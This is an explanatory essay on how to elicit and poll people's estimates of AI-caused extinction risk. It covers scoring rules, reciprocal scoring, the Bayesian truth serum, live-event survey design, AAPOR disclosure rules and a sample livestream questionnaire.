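Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower scores are better. Only the first term depends on what they report, and it is zero when *p* = *q*, so their best forecast is the probability they believe.

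The incentive to answer honestly is very weak for small chances. A person who believes 0.1% but reports 1% adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to their expected score. If each full point costs them $100, that exaggeration costs less than a cent. The rule also assumes that people try to maximise their average winnings. Organisers can instead offer bets, as *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* describes for experimenters. Suppose Tom prefers $10 if it rains to a 10% chance of $10, but prefers a 30% chance of $10 to the rain bet. His probability of rain is the point between 10% and 30% where his preference switches.

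Neither method works for extinction. If organisers promise to pay in 2101, nobody can collect after an extinction, so people have a reason to consider only what they would earn if it doesn't happen. They would then earn the most by forecasting 0%, whatever they believe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee how likely a firm is to go bankrupt when the firm would pay for the answer after the bankruptcy.

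Researchers can score people on near-future questions and see whether the better forecasters agree about extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both underestimated progress in AI, so their record gives no clear reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk over the other's. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

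### Predicting one another

Another substitute is to score forecasts against other people's forecasts. The simplest version pays people when their answers match, but this gives them a reason to hide what they know. In Lehmann's example, a person who recognises an animal in a photo as an Iberian lynx does better to answer "lynx", because few others will know the species.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a more elaborate version. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and the closest predictions earn the most. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question thoroughly, they should do the same.

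Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast ten short-term outcomes such as temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to match the actual outcomes, a second competed by trying to match the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. The median time spent on the survey was 44 minutes in the second group and 37 in the third. But Lehmann points out that the second group was predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves. Predicting a team of equals might not have worked as well.

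The method also fails if everyone shares a bias. Suppose both teams have watched the same alarming livestream and settled on 40%, although the best evidence supports 5%. Each team predicts the other's 40%, and everyone wins the full reward. A dissenter who believes 5% would also do best by submitting 40%. Karger and colleagues recognise this danger but argue that forecasters won't expect bias from a team with a strong record. But nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI also overestimated others' long-range forecasts, so under reciprocal scoring they would have submitted figures that were too high.

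### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents choose an answer from a list and also predict what share of people will choose each option. The score of someone who chooses option *j* is:

ln(*x*ⱼ / *y*ⱼ) + *α* × Σ *x*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ)

Here *x* is the share of people who chose an option, *y* is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it, and *p* is the respondent's own prediction. The sum covers all the options, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first part of the formula rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

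Suppose the question is whether AI has more than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes get ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41 for their answer, and those who said no get ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. With *α* = 1, everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are 0.38 and −0.16.

Respondents did not know the result in advance, so they could not tell that "yes" was the better answer. Prelec argues that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who privately thinks "yes" will usually expect more people to say yes than someone who thinks "no" does. That person therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, which makes "yes" their best answer. This holds only if the other respondents are honest and all start from similar assumptions.

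Few respondents could follow the formula, so researchers usually just tell them that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and notes that most tests of the serum actually measure the effect of this promise. The promise seems to work. In one experiment, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77% on average. Those who were asked hypothetically but heard the promise said 47%, close to the 44% given by people who really had to donate. In another experiment, 81% of students supported a donation in a hypothetical vote, compared with 66% in a hypothetical vote after hearing the promise and 40% in a real vote.

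But nobody can guarantee that everyone else will be honest, so a pollster who makes this promise may be misleading respondents to get honest answers. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too weak to recommend them yet. In a test of a related method, online workers quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people paid a fixed fee were more truthful.

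The serum can't correct a shared bias either. If an anchor has raised everyone's estimate to 40%, the serum rewards them for honestly reporting 40%. Few people have much reason to lie in an anonymous poll about AI, so rewards would probably do more to make them think longer than to make them honest. That may be worth paying for in a small panel of forecasters but not in a national poll.

### Changes to a live event

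Organisers can prevent some of the problems at live events by collecting private answers before the talk. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who wrote down their answers first copied others much less. Organisers should also hide the results until the poll closes, even though watching the numbers come in is exciting.

Someone other than the speaker should ask the questions, preferably a person whose views the audience doesn't know. This should weaken demand effects but can't remove them, because the audience still knows who is about to speak. A small show may also be unable to afford an outside researcher.

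A comparison audience requires a second talk on another subject. Organisers who can't arrange one can ask a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it. Because each person answers only once, nobody can change an earlier answer to please the speaker or repeat it to seem consistent. People asked afterwards may still guess what the speaker hopes to hear, and those who leave early will be missing from the second set of answers.

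This design needs a large audience. With 180 people and a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 9 points, so a rise of 6.4 points like the one at Harvard could easily be due to chance. With 800 people, the margin would be about 4 points.

A follow-up a month later would show whether any change lasted. Many people won't reply, so the organisers should report how those who do had answered at the event. A lasting change wouldn't prove persuasion, since the anchors in the recession experiment still affected answers nine days later. But if the rise has disappeared, the speaker can't claim to have changed minds for long.

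### What professional codes require

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires pollsters to publish who sponsored and conducted a survey, how they recruited people, the dates, the number of interviews and the exact wording. They must also disclose anything that came before the questions and might reasonably have influenced the answers. For the livestream poll, that includes the forty-minute talk.

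The 400 viewers were volunteers. For such samples, pollsters may publish a margin of error only if they explain the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they must say that they haven't provided a margin of error, and what this may mean for conclusions about a wider population. The host therefore shouldn't present the average as accurate to within 3 points. Within 30 days of a request, pollsters must also release the records needed to calculate the participation rate.

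AAPOR members pledge not to campaign "under the guise of conducting research", though a campaign group may sponsor genuine research if it discloses its role. If a sponsor misrepresents a result in public, the researchers must correct it in a forum as similar as possible to the original. During the survey, pollsters may withhold details that could bias the answers. The 2026 version of AAPOR's rules adds that nobody should call AI-generated answers a "poll" or "survey".

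AAPOR's code doesn't require disclosure of the full distribution of answers. For estimates of extinction risk, the distribution is at least as important as the margin of error, because a median can hide deep disagreement. The code also gives little guidance on how to write a good question. It binds only AAPOR's members, and most livestream hosts have probably never heard of it.

### A script for the livestream

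The host in the opening example asked viewers to type the chance that AI ends badly. A more honest version could begin with a moderator posting a link before the talk and reading this aloud:

"Please take two minutes to fill in this anonymous form before we start, and keep your answers out of the chat for now. We'll have a few more questions after the talk. If you don't know, please say so."

The form would ask:

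1. Before today, how much had you thought about whether AI could cause human extinction? (Not at all, a little, a lot)
2. What is the chance that humans will be extinct by the end of 2100, for any reason?
3. What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100?
4. What is the main reason for your answer to question 3?

Questions 2 and 3 would offer "I don't know" as an answer. The form would randomly give half the viewers a text box that accepts any percentage or "1 in X". The other half would choose from a list: zero, under 1 in 10,000, 1–10 in 10,000, 10–100 in 10,000, 100–1,000 in 10,000, 1,000–5,000 in 10,000, and over 5,000 in 10,000. The form would repeat question 3 after the talk and a month later, and viewers would enter a code word of their own so the host could match their answers.

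"Human extinction" replaces "ends badly" because each question should cover only one outcome. A host who also cares about permanent loss of control should ask about it separately. The date gives everyone the same period to consider. Question 1 comes before the talk because a talk can change how much people think they knew, which was a weakness of the Harvard survey. Question 2 comes before question 3 because AAPOR advises putting general questions first. The host can also check whether the answers to those two questions are coherent.

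The moderator truthfully mentions "a few more questions" without saying that one is a repeat, which gives viewers less of a hint that their answers should change. There are two formats because the list may make tiny chances look normal, while the text box may lead more people to answer 50%. If the results differ, the host should show both.

The announcement needs rewriting as well. With invented figures, it might read: "About 2,000 people watched, and 640 filled in the form before the talk. Of these, 210 said they didn't know. The median estimate was 4% among those who typed a number, and between 1% and 10% among those who chose from the list. Our viewers chose to watch a programme about AI risk, so we can't infer from their answers what the public thinks." The host could also link to the full distribution and the question wording.

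### Objections

Every answer format affects the answers, and the list in the script will too. Research cited by Pighin et al. (2023) found that people judge a chance to be higher when it appears as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000", though the two are equal. A sceptic could therefore say that the script only replaces one arbitrary number with another. This objection is strong against publishing one number from one format, but much weaker against publishing results from two, because readers can then see how much the format mattered. Some formats, such as a slider that moves only in whole points, are also worse than others whatever the true answer is.

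Precise wording may put some people off, but it doesn't have to add much length. "What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100?" is only seven words longer than "What is the chance that AI ends badly?" It still fails the clarity test, because it doesn't explain what counts as AI causing an extinction. A full definition might take a paragraph, and AAPOR's advice to keep questions short is sensible for viewers waiting for a show to start. If interviews beforehand show that people understand the short version in much the same way, the full definition isn't worth losing respondents over. The host can check whether the form is too demanding by counting how many people start it but don't finish.

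The hardest objection is that careful campaigners may lose attention to less careful rivals. A campaigner who reports that viewers' median estimate was 4%, or between 1% and 10%, may get no coverage, while a rival's 54% makes the news. Only the careful campaigners lose coverage, but everyone who uses polls benefits from their restraint.

Campaigners who ask more honestly may lose less than they fear. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about existential risk were the least effective at mobilising people, so a frightening percentage may not be a campaign's best material. Campaigners can also argue for action from a low number, since even a small chance of everyone dying is a good reason for concern. And critics can easily discredit an inflated figure once they learn that it came from a livestream chat.

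Still, a correction usually gets less attention than the original headline, and some careless campaigners will never face one. Journalists could reduce these campaigners' advantage by asking for the exact question wording, the number of people who didn't answer and what respondents heard beforehand, and by not reporting polls that lack these details.
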